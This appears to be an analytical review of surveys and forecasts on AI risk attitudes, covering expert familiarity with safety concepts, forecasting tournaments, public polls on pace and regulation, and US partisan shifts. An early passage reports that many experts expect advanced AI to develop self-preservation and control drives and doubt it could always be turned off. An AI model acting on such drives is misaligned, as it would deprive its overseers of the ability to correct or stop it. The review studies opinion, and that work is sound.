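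The least concerned participants knew the least about AI safety concepts. Field calls the link strong, but the main correlation reported, between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, is a modest -0.23. That is about as strong as the link between agreeableness and liking AI.

Only 15% of people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always turn off an AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. But about 25 people were familiar with the concept, and they probably included the seven safety researchers, none of whom can have agreed with the statement, since their average score was 1.29. Without those seven, the share would be roughly a fifth, and the difference from 41% could easily be due to chance. Much of the apparent effect of knowledge may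 therefore come from these seven researchers.

The row on self-preservation also suggests that ignorance is not the main explanation. Academics, engineers and safety researchers gave similar ratings, and 51% of all respondents expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge. Instrumental convergence predicts that advanced AI will try to preserve itself. If the sceptics had never met this idea, academics and engineers should have been much less likely than safety researchers to expect such behaviour. Many experts seem to accept this part of the argument without knowing the term. They disagree more about whether people could still turn the system off.

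### Does learning cause the concern?

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The correlation between unfamiliarity and scepticism has at least two other possible explanations. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and so learn the vocabulary. Or some people may enjoy speculating about the distant future, which leads them both to read this literature and to find it persuasive.

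Field's survey included a randomised experiment, which can separate these accounts. Each participant read one of four short texts and then rated the nine statements again. Three of the texts were warnings: a summary of the risks by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay about dangerous technologies by Bill Joy, and a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was an ordinary magazine article about preventing misuse of AI that did not mention extinction. Participants rated Russell's text as the most convincing. They became very slightly more concerned on average after reading, but none of the effects was statistically significant.

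This is weaker evidence that the two worldviews resist change than Field takes it to be. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, a simple comparison of two texts would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale, and few people change their minds that much in five minutes. The experiment rules out the idea that sceptical experts need only a quick explanation, but months of study might still change their views.

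A longer event did change some minds. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, and matched the two sets of answers for 89 people. They asked each person to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and recorded how much each had already heard or read about the arguments.

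| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 |

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk and no follow-up to test whether the change lasted. People may also have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard.

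The estimates people gave before the event may be more informative than how those estimates changed. People who had read a great deal about the arguments started with estimates much like those of newcomers. If each extra hour of reading raised a person's worry, the well-read should have started higher. However, everyone had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so newcomers who weren't worried had probably stayed at home. This also makes it hard to say how the talk would have affected a typical newcomer.

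The self-described experts were the only group in which nobody became more worried. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the possibility that systems trained on human writing will understand human values more easily. That may be right, but the group's entire decline in worry came from two people. It is at least as likely that the experts already knew the arguments and saw no reason to change their minds.

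### When informed people argue it out

If disagreement about AI came mainly from ignorance, it should shrink when well-informed people on both sides explain their reasons to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in two projects. They are several years old, but no later study has really replaced them.

Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were a mixture of superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting political and economic events, and experts on particular risks. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives both to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Grace and colleagues give the resulting median estimates of the chance that AI drives humanity extinct by 2100:

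- superforecasters: 0.38%
- experts on nuclear and biological risks: 2%
- AI experts: 3%
- general experts on existential risk: 4.75%

After months of argument, the AI experts still thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Knowledge of AI can't fully explain the gap, because experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics gave nearly the same answer as the AI experts. Perhaps studying disasters makes people think they are more likely, or perhaps people who already think they are likely choose to study them. The AI experts' median was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 10%.

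In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people from opposite sides to examine more closely why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a "concerned" group of experts and a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other.

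The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed less about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. The median probability given to extinction or other severe harm over that period was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such harm might come and whether it would mean extinction.

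These results count against the simple claims that knowing more about AI alarms people or that it calms them. The superforecasters spent a long time with the arguments for concern and remained unconvinced, so knowing the arguments doesn't always make people worry. The concerned experts stayed worried after hearing the best replies from some of the world's most accurate forecasters, so their fear was not a misunderstanding that explanation could clear up.

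Ordinary people's estimates are much less stable. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment from the same research programme in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave far lower estimates, and different ways of asking produced answers nearly a million times apart. Before concluding from a study that knowledge raises or lowers the public's estimates of extinction risk, researchers have to rule out the possibility that the way the question was asked caused the difference.

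### Who has predicted AI progress best?

Researchers can't yet check forecasts about 2100, but they can check which groups have been right about AI so far. Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Events they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

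| Prediction | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark of very hard problems by the end of 2026 | Todd, who was more bullish than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on the LiveCodeBench Pro programming benchmark by the end of 2026 | Todd, well above the average of every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
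| AI solves a long-standing open problem in mathematics around 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026 |

Many of the forecasts came from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. That was bolder than the 2054 estimate from the survey of AI researchers.

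Todd was partly scoring himself, since he had argued in 2025 that general AI might well arrive by 2030, and he chose which predictions to discuss. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* assesses a different set of predictions more favorably. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But the same forecasters' larger errors were also underestimates, by about 13 points on a set of computer tasks and by 20 on a cybersecurity benchmark.

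Forecasters who are alarmed about AI have made the opposite mistake and overestimated its speed. The scenario *AI 2027* described a rapid advance to superintelligence. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%. At that pace, a year of progress in the scenario would take 16 months. On this record, the alarmed forecasters still predicted the speed of AI better than the calm ones.

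AI experts' record of forecasting benchmarks doesn't show whether they are right about the danger. The chance that AI causes extinction this century is the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives, multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone, and a record on benchmarks tests only the first part. Suppose AI experts were certain that such AI would arrive by 2100, so that their 3% estimate of extinction risk reflected only how dangerous they thought it would be. Superforecasters who agreed with them about the danger would reach their own estimate of 0.38% only if they gave such AI about a 13% chance of arriving by then. If they gave it a higher chance, they must also have thought it would be less dangerous than the experts did, and underestimating progress can't explain the whole gap.

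AI researchers have treated how soon powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be as separate questions. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which they expected an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, while the average probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%.

The danger from AI also depends on things that benchmark forecasters have no special skill at predicting, such as whether governments act and whether companies take care. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, December 2026) reviews an essay from before ChatGPT in which Daniel Kokotajlo tried to predict the years up to 2026. Most of the essay's technical predictions held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and later work as agents, but most of its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture did not.

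## Who wants AI developed faster, and whether that is the opposite of worry

People who argue about AI online often sort each other into "doomers", who fear it, and "accelerationists", who want it sooner. Field complains that the debate has turned tribal. The labels imply a single scale with worry at one end and support for acceleration at the other. If attitudes worked like that, a pollster could predict how fast someone wanted AI developed from how dangerous they thought it was.

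### Fear without a wish to stop, and the reverse

In September 2026, the London polling company Public First asked 2,064 American adults about the risks of AI and the pace of its development, in an online poll for Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity: 17% were "almost certain" that it could, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. A smaller share, 48%, said that AI was already good enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because of the benefits.

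At least 15% of respondents (63 minus 48) therefore saw a moderate risk or worse but did not choose the pause. The true share is probably higher, since some people who saw little risk of extinction will have chosen the pause for other reasons. The prospect of falling behind other countries also made people hesitate. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down to reduce the risk if their country might lose ground.

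Worry and caution went together to some extent. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that Kamala Harris's 2024 voters were more likely than Donald Trump's to see at least a moderate risk (70% vs. 60%) and less likely to want AI development to continue (28% vs. 40%). But the "almost certain" answer was equally common in both groups, so the most frightened people weren't concentrated among Harris voters, who were keener on a pause.

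People can also want AI to slow down without expecting it to kill everyone. In a YouGov poll from late May and early June, 65% of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly. The poll also asked about the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim, without naming him, that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. So at least 15% of adults rejected the claim but still thought AI was advancing too quickly, perhaps because of concerns about jobs, scams or their children's schooling.

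People can want AI developed more slowly and still support innovation. In an AP-NORC poll reported by Fortune, about half of adults said that promoting technological innovation should be a high priority for the government, and 64% said that AI was developing too fast, so more than a tenth must have said both.

### How many people want speed?

Support for faster AI development depends mostly on the alternative a poll question offers. Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between a careful approach and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In *AI Crosstabs* (2026), the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 whether the federal government should focus on avoiding new review requirements and helping American companies develop AI quickly, or on reviewing advanced models for serious risks before release.

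| Poll | Answer favouring speed | Share | Main alternative | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too slowly | 1% | Too quickly | 65% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too slowly | 8% | Too fast | 64% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Help companies develop AI quickly | 19% | Review models before release | 69% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop rapidly to stay ahead | about 20% | Develop carefully | about 80% |
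| Politico, September 2026 | Continue building for the benefits | 31% | Pause | 48% |

Most of the people who chose "continue" or "develop quickly" are probably content with a fast pace of AI development and object to interference, but don't think the pace is too slow. Perhaps a fifth to a third of Americans might support a politician who wants few restrictions, but very few of them want AI developed faster.

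It isn't clear why so many more people said "too slow" in AP-NORC's poll than in YouGov's. AP-NORC asked about AI technology in the United States, which may have made some people think of foreign rivals.

These preferences may also be shallow. Balara (2026) reports a Fox News poll from May in which 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that AI came last of 13 issues when a September poll asked 1,502 registered voters which they cared about. An organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had campaigned against, commissioned that poll, so it had no obvious reason to make AI look unimportant.

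### Who they are

Polls reach so few people who want AI developed faster that the group is hard to describe. Labow gives a party breakdown for "too fast" but not for "too slow". In AP-NORC's poll of 2,140 people, the 8% in this group are only about 170 respondents. If 60% of them were men, the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. In a poll of 1,000 where 2% say "too slowly", the group is only 20 people and the margin of error exceeds 20 points.

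Careless answers also make it hard to profile the people who choose "too slowly". If 3% of respondents pick one of three answers at random, about 1% of the sample will choose "too slowly" by chance, which is the total share YouGov found. That group might therefore consist largely of people who didn't read the question.

AIPI's tables are more useful because its "develop AI quickly" group has about 190 members. The next table also shows who wanted light-touch oversight, where companies mostly test their own models and the government steps in after problems occur.

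| Likely voters | Number surveyed | Help companies develop AI quickly | Light-touch oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 474 | 25% | 27% |
| Women | 533 | 14% | 14% |
| Democrats | 362 | 18% | 15% |
| Independents and others | 305 | 16% | 23% |
| Republicans | 339 | 23% | 24% |
| Aged 18–34 | 215 | 28% | 30% |
| Aged 35–49 | 282 | 19% | 20% |
| Aged 50–64 | 204 | 25% | 25% |
| Aged 65 and over | 306 | 9% | 12% |
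| Four-year degree | 320 | 17% | 22% |
| No four-year degree | 687 | 21% | 20% |

Answers to the question about rapid development differed more by gender than by party or education. The 11-point gap between men and women is too wide to be due to chance, but the 5-point gap between Republicans and Democrats could be. Republican men, the stereotypical accelerationists, were only a minority of the people who wanted the government to help companies move quickly. Nearly two-fifths of that group were women, and about a third were Democrats.

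In another question in the same poll, 69% of men and 61% of women supported a formal safety review for advanced models. Men were also more likely to oppose the review, because more women were unsure.

The results for age conflict. Young adults were the most in favour of rapid development in AIPI's poll, and YouGov found adults under 45 more likely than older people to call the pace about right (28% versus 18%). But Fox News found that voters under 30 leaned towards caution while those aged 65 and over leaned towards speed, and AP-NORC also found more concern about pace among people under 30 than among those over 60. AIPI and YouGov use online panels, which have had problems with bogus answers from young people, whereas AP-NORC uses a random sample. AIPI weighted its results using attention checks, but this may not have solved the problem. AP-NORC's result therefore deserves more weight, but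 age is a poor guide to views on pace until there are better data.

Neither AIPI nor the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asked about regulation, breaks its answers down by income. Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does break them down by AI use. In June and July, 8% of adults said that the government had done too much to regulate AI, including 13% of those who had not used AI in the past month and 6% of heavy users. The non-users are unlikely to be enthusiasts, since 54% of them expected AI to be bad for the country and 9% expected it to be good. Some people probably object to any regulation, and a question about regulation does not distinguish them from people who want AI sooner.

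### Researchers, engineers and founders

There is little evidence on how fast specialists want AI developed. Field also asked his 111 AI experts when humanity should build artificial general intelligence. The options were never, "eventually, but not soon", soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". Views in industry varied more, and Field writes that "36" preferred rapid development. This must mean 36%, or five people, because the averages he reports for industry imply only 14 respondents. A sample that small is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 13% to 65%.

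How soon these experts wanted general AI was related to how dangerous they thought it was. Those who wanted it soon tended to agree that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI (an average of 3.4 out of 5), while those who never wanted it tended to disagree (1.8). But only 17% of the experts agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, and average agreement among industry respondents was 1.86.

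Experts' trust in AI companies depends partly on where they work. In its 2024 survey of AI experts, Pew Research Center found that 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Company employees may know their employers better, or may be loyal to them. Experts' trust matters for acceleration because a policy of few restrictions leaves most safety decisions to companies, but Pew did not ask the experts how fast AI should develop.

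In the best-known study of technology founders' politics, *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019) surveyed technology entrepreneurs and compared them with other groups, including campaign donors. The entrepreneurs were liberal on redistribution, social issues and globalisation but conservative on regulation, a combination that was rare among other wealthy Americans. This suggests that founders may oppose AI rules because they dislike regulation in general, even if they are liberal on other subjects and think AI could do harm. The survey predates ChatGPT and did not cover the pace of AI development, and founders' politics may have changed since.

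Psychologists don't seem to have published a comparable study of accelerationists' personalities. We can't infer their personalities from the traits linked with liking AI, such as agreeableness, because people who like AI often want it restricted.

### The case for acceleration

Supporters of acceleration usually argue that delay leads to deaths, that China will not wait, and that regulators will do more harm than good. A person can accept any of these arguments and still be quite worried about AI.

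The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." If AI will eventually cure diseases, prevent accidents and make poor people richer, every year of delay means avoidable deaths. These deaths attract less attention than an accident would, because nobody can identify the people a missing technology would have saved.

A rough calculation shows what the argument requires. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would cost 6 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. Counting only these deaths, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than

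6 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07 percentage points

If AI would prevent every death, the threshold rises to about 0.7 points. Now take two people who both put the chance of extinction at 5%, and who both think that a year's delay would reduce it by 0.1 points. The one who expects AI to prevent a tenth of deaths should want the delay, and the one who expects it to prevent them all should not. They are equally worried and disagree about pace because they disagree about the benefits. (The calculation ignores future generations, who would make extinction much worse and lower both thresholds.)

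The argument about China doesn't depend on expecting great benefits from AI. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, a rival government will build the dangerous systems anyway. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, names President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House adviser David Sacks among those who say that regulation could cause America to lose its lead. The argument counts against America slowing down alone, but not against an agreement under which both countries slow down.

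Polls differ on how persuasive voters find the argument that the US must lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports strong support for American leadership among 2,000 people. But Swartz, whose firm surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, found that a majority preferred stricter regulation even if it might let China take the lead. Both results can be true, because people can value leadership highly and value safety more.

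In an earlier poll, America's New Majority Project, a political group, asked the same people twice about AI policy. After they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, 33% preferred policies to develop AI as quickly as possible, which the group calls "a 14% increase". If that means 14 percentage points, the share had been 19%. Half still preferred limits on development. The argument evidently moved some people, though the poll measured only its immediate effect.

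The remaining reason is distrust of regulators. In AIPI's summary of the opposing case, a formal review of AI models could create red tape, slow innovation and give officials too much control over which products reach the public. Critics also worry that large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules but smaller competitors can't.

In 2024, 62% of American adults and 53% of AI experts told Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, yet majorities of both groups worried more about too little regulation than too much. AIPI found that 28% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans opposed safety testing by the federal government. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think that AI is moving too fast, so those who opposed testing were probably objecting to the Trump administration running it, not to caution.

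### What predicts support for regulation in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the most thorough test of how worry relates to policy, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation, and used a regression to see which characteristics predicted the answers.

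People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, as were people who knew more about AI. Support also rose with age, education and income. Gender, occupation, left–right ideology, trust in government and trust in technology companies made no significant difference. The result for knowledge counts against the view that people want AI regulated because they don't understand it.

Lundgren and Tallberg then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random, so their choices show how much each feature matters by itself. Each proposal for regulating AI aimed at either innovation or safety, put either the government or companies in charge, and operated either nationally or internationally.

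People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, about four times the difference for either of the other features. This understates the preference, because in many pairs both proposals had the same aim. If the researchers randomised each feature independently, the two proposals would have had different aims in half the pairs, and in those pairs people would have chosen the safety proposal about 62% of the time.

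The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them personally. Ideology again made no difference. Worry and support for acceleration are therefore partly opposites, and perceived risk predicts people's position better than their politics does. However, even proposals aimed at innovation got average ratings above the midpoint. Many people seem to want both innovation and rules, which a question about "faster or slower" can't measure.

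The seven-country average may hide national differences. Only about 2,000 of the participants were American, so a link between ideology and views on regulation in the United States could disappear in the pooled results. The preference for safety over innovation was strong in the UK, Germany and the United States, modest in India and not statistically significant in China (p = 0.072). People with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did but were keener on putting the government in charge, so wanting innovation doesn't always go with distrusting regulators.

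### What a proper measure would ask

No validated scale of pace preference seems to exist. A single question with three answers can't distinguish someone who expects great benefits from someone who fears China or dislikes regulators. A better questionnaire would measure these separately, with a mixture of statements for and against speed, such as:

- **Pace itself:** "Companies should release more capable AI as soon as they can build it." "I would rather wait longer for AI's benefits than accept a higher risk of a serious accident."
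- **Benefits forgone:** "Slowing AI down would cost many lives."
- **Rivalry:** "My country should slow AI development only if its rivals do the same."
- **Regulators:** "Government rules on AI would probably do more good than harm."
- **Kind of AI:** "AI that diagnoses disease should develop faster." "AI that can do any job a human can should develop more slowly."

Researchers would also need to ask people how probable they think a catastrophe is, as a percentage, and how worried they feel. They could check whether answers about the pace of AI development are stable from month to month and whether they predict behavior such as signing a petition or donating to a campaign. If worry and support for acceleration were opposite ends of one scale, their scores would have a correlation close to -1 after correction for measurement error.

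Finding enough accelerationists would be the expensive part. If 2% of the public think AI is being developed too slowly, a random sample would need 10,000 people to include about 200 of them. Researchers could recruit more cheaply from online groups that campaign for acceleration, but people who join a campaign may differ from those who hold the same opinion and don't campaign.

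## Party loyalty and whether AI is becoming a partisan issue

American Republicans used to be more uneasy about AI than Democrats. They are now less uneasy, and on some questions the parties differ by more than 20 percentage points. There are two main theories of how parties come to divide over a hazard. One is that people judge risks in ways that keep them in good standing with their own social group. The other is that they take their opinions from politicians they trust. The theories make different predictions about AI, and the reversal between the American parties helps to test them.

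### How the parties changed places

In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). Pew's figures for each party include independents who lean towards it. Since 2023, the Republican figure had fallen by 9 points and the Democratic one had risen by 5. The national figure hardly changed because these shifts nearly cancelled out.

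The table shows this question and three others that pollsters have asked more than once. The Pew figures on confidence come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The question on human extinction comes from YouGov, which compared liberals with conservatives instead of Democrats with Republicans.

| View | Date | Democrats (or liberals) | Republicans (or conservatives) | Gap in points |
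|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023 | 46% | 59% | -13 |
| | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | 2024 | 54% | 70% | -16 |
| | February 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | -1 |
| | February 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 | 42% | 45% | -3 |
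| | September 2026 | 61% | 44% | 17 |

On all four questions, Democrats or liberals became more worried relative to the other side, by between 13 and 29 points.

The largest shift, in confidence in the government, is the least informative about attitudes to AI. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, and people tend to trust a government more when their own party runs it. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Anderson and Bishop. For the European Union, the figures were 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats. Democrats' greater trust in the EU than in the United States probably reflects their opinion of Trump.

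A change of president explains the other shifts less directly. Republicans and Democrats had equally low confidence in AI companies in 2024 but differed by 12 points in 2026. In a poll of company reputations that Axios (2026) published with the Harris Poll in May, OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point higher in 2024.

The rise in concern about extinction came entirely from liberals, whose concern increased by 19 points while that of conservatives stayed the same. A theory of partisan division therefore has to explain the increase among liberals as well as the lack of change among conservatives.

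Democrats and Republicans also differ widely on how serious AI's risks are. The Economist/YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,401 registered voters on 18–21 September and found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks "very serious". This 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans isn't comparable with the 1-point gap 15 months earlier, because "very serious" is a stronger answer than "more concerned than excited". Pew Research Center repeated its own question in June 2026 but published the results only by age, so its figures by party stop in 2025.

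### Cultural cognition: fitting in with the group

The Cultural Cognition Project, a group of scholars that includes the Yale law professor Dan Kahan, studies how people's values shape their beliefs about risk. Its members use "cultural cognition" to mean the tendency to fit beliefs about disputed facts to the values that define one's group. Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* presents cultural cognition as one of several ways to test an older theory by Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky.

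Suppose a rancher in a conservative county reads that climate change is an emergency. His opinion has almost no effect on the climate, so being wrong about the science does him very little harm. But if he comes to believe it, his neighbours may start to treat him as an outsider, and he could lose friends and customers. He therefore has a personal interest in believing what they believe, even though everyone would be better off if people followed the best evidence.

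Partisans look harder for flaws in studies they dislike, and more readily regard a scientist as an expert if the scientist agrees with their group. They don't consciously decide to ignore the evidence. Kahan, Jenkins‐Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*, found evidence that values shape even what people think most scientists believe. Two groups that disagree can therefore both claim to be following the experts.

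The theory predicts that knowledge makes the division worse, because people who are good at reasoning are also good at finding reasons to keep their group's view. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested this in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy*. Americans with the highest science literacy and technical reasoning ability were the most divided by their values over climate change, not the most worried about it. According to a summary on the Law & Public Policy Blog of Temple University's law school, people who favoured equality and collective responsibility rated the risk high, while people who favoured authority and individual freedom rated it low.

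That pattern has another possible explanation. If two people trust different newspapers and sensibly update their beliefs based on what they read, their views will diverge, and more so the more they read, even if neither is protecting a place in a group. The 2012 result shows that ignorance doesn't explain the division over climate change, but it is weaker evidence about people's motives.

Cultural cognition predicts that the partisan gap over AI will follow people's values and be widest among the best informed. The gap should also be slow to reverse, because values change slowly. The theory is less clear about which side should worry more, because many conservatives value free enterprise as well as order and tradition. Valuing free enterprise might lead people to play down AI's dangers because they dislike restrictions on industry, while valuing order and tradition might lead them to fear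 a technology that disrupts both.

### Elite cues: following trusted leaders

An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or other trusted figure about what to think on an issue. According to the theory, people rely on these cues because most have little time for most political questions. For example, a voter who has never thought about AI regulation might oppose it after hearing that a politician she admires does, because she has trusted this politician on other subjects and it saves her a lot of reading. A supporter of the other party who hears the same statement may take it as a reason to support regulation.

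Attitudes to AI seem open to this kind of influence. The technology is complicated, and voters ranked it last of 13 issues in the September poll that Gold reported, so many of them probably don't have firm views.

Elite cues should produce a partisan gap only after party leaders take different sides, and the gap should change when the leaders change their positions. It should be small when leaders of the same party disagree with each other. Like cultural cognition, the elite-cue theory predicts that well-informed people will be more divided, because they are more likely to have heard what their leaders think. A wider partisan gap among people who know a lot about AI would therefore fit both theories, so the timing of the change is a better test.

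### What the timing suggests

The reversal is hard to explain by values alone. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about AI in every Pew survey from 2021 until the parties drew level in 2025. Republicans can't have changed their basic values that much in two years, but the parties' relationship with the AI industry changed much more. John Gerzema, chief executive of The Harris Poll, told Axios that the public had seen large technology companies as "more left, more progressive" for a decade, and that AI companies other than Anthropic have since shifted to the right.

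Supporters of cultural cognition could reply that people's associations with AI changed. In 2023 a conservative might have associated it with liberal companies in San Francisco, and in 2026 with American industry competing against China. That would explain the reversal, but people presumably learned the new association largely from politicians and company leaders, so this version of the theory is close to the theory of elite cues.

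Anthropic's reputation differed by only 1 point between the parties in the Axios Harris poll, compared with 12 points for OpenAI, the other AI company in the poll. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A cue from the administration explains the difference more easily than Republicans' pro-business values, which should have warmed them to both companies. But this compares only two companies, which differ in many other ways, including how well known they are.

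Elite cues explain the rise in Democratic concern less well. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited grew by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while a Democrat was president. National concern grew by the same amount, so Republican concern must have risen at about the same rate. Both parties were probably reacting to the same news, such as the release of ChatGPT. Party differences matter more after 2023, when Democrats kept most of their concern or became more concerned, while Republicans became less concerned.

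Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of AI is reassuring some Republicans, but it could equally have made Democrats more suspicious. On the question about extinction, liberals became more worried and conservatives did not. This could mean that liberals reacted against Trump, but the results would look the same if alarming news had worried liberals and Trump's optimism had kept it from worrying conservatives.

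### Majorities in both parties, with different intensity

Polls from 2026 can be read as showing that AI divides the parties deeply or hardly at all. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) calls AI a "relatively nonpartisan issue". In its June survey, 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. In a September AP-NORC poll, majorities of both parties said AI was developing too fast, but the Democratic majority was 22 points larger.

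Part of the explanation is that the questions use different thresholds for concern. Suppose worry about AI follows a bell curve in each party. If 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks very serious, the average Democrat is about 0.6 standard deviations more worried than the average Republican. AP-NORC's figures of 76% and 54% imply almost the same difference. This difference is about twice the gender gap on whether AI will do more harm than good in daily life.

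If a question required much less worry for a yes, 84% of Republicans might say yes. With the same difference of 0.6 standard deviations, about 95% of Democrats would too. The partisan gap would then be 11 points instead of 24, because most people in both parties would be worried enough to say yes.

This accounts for only about half of the contrast, since the Wisconsin survey found a gap of 1 point, not 11, so something else must differ between the surveys. Democrats may have become more worried over the summer, or the Wisconsin question may have made people think of risks that worry both parties equally, such as misinformation. The Wisconsin survey is good evidence that few Republicans think AI is harmless, but poor evidence that they are as worried as Democrats.

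The parties also differ on some of what the government should prioritize. According to Labow, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that it was highly important to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with countries like China, while Democrats gave more weight to limiting environmental harm. When these priorities conflict, someone who wants human control but puts competition with China first may reject a slowdown that someone who puts the environment first would welcome.

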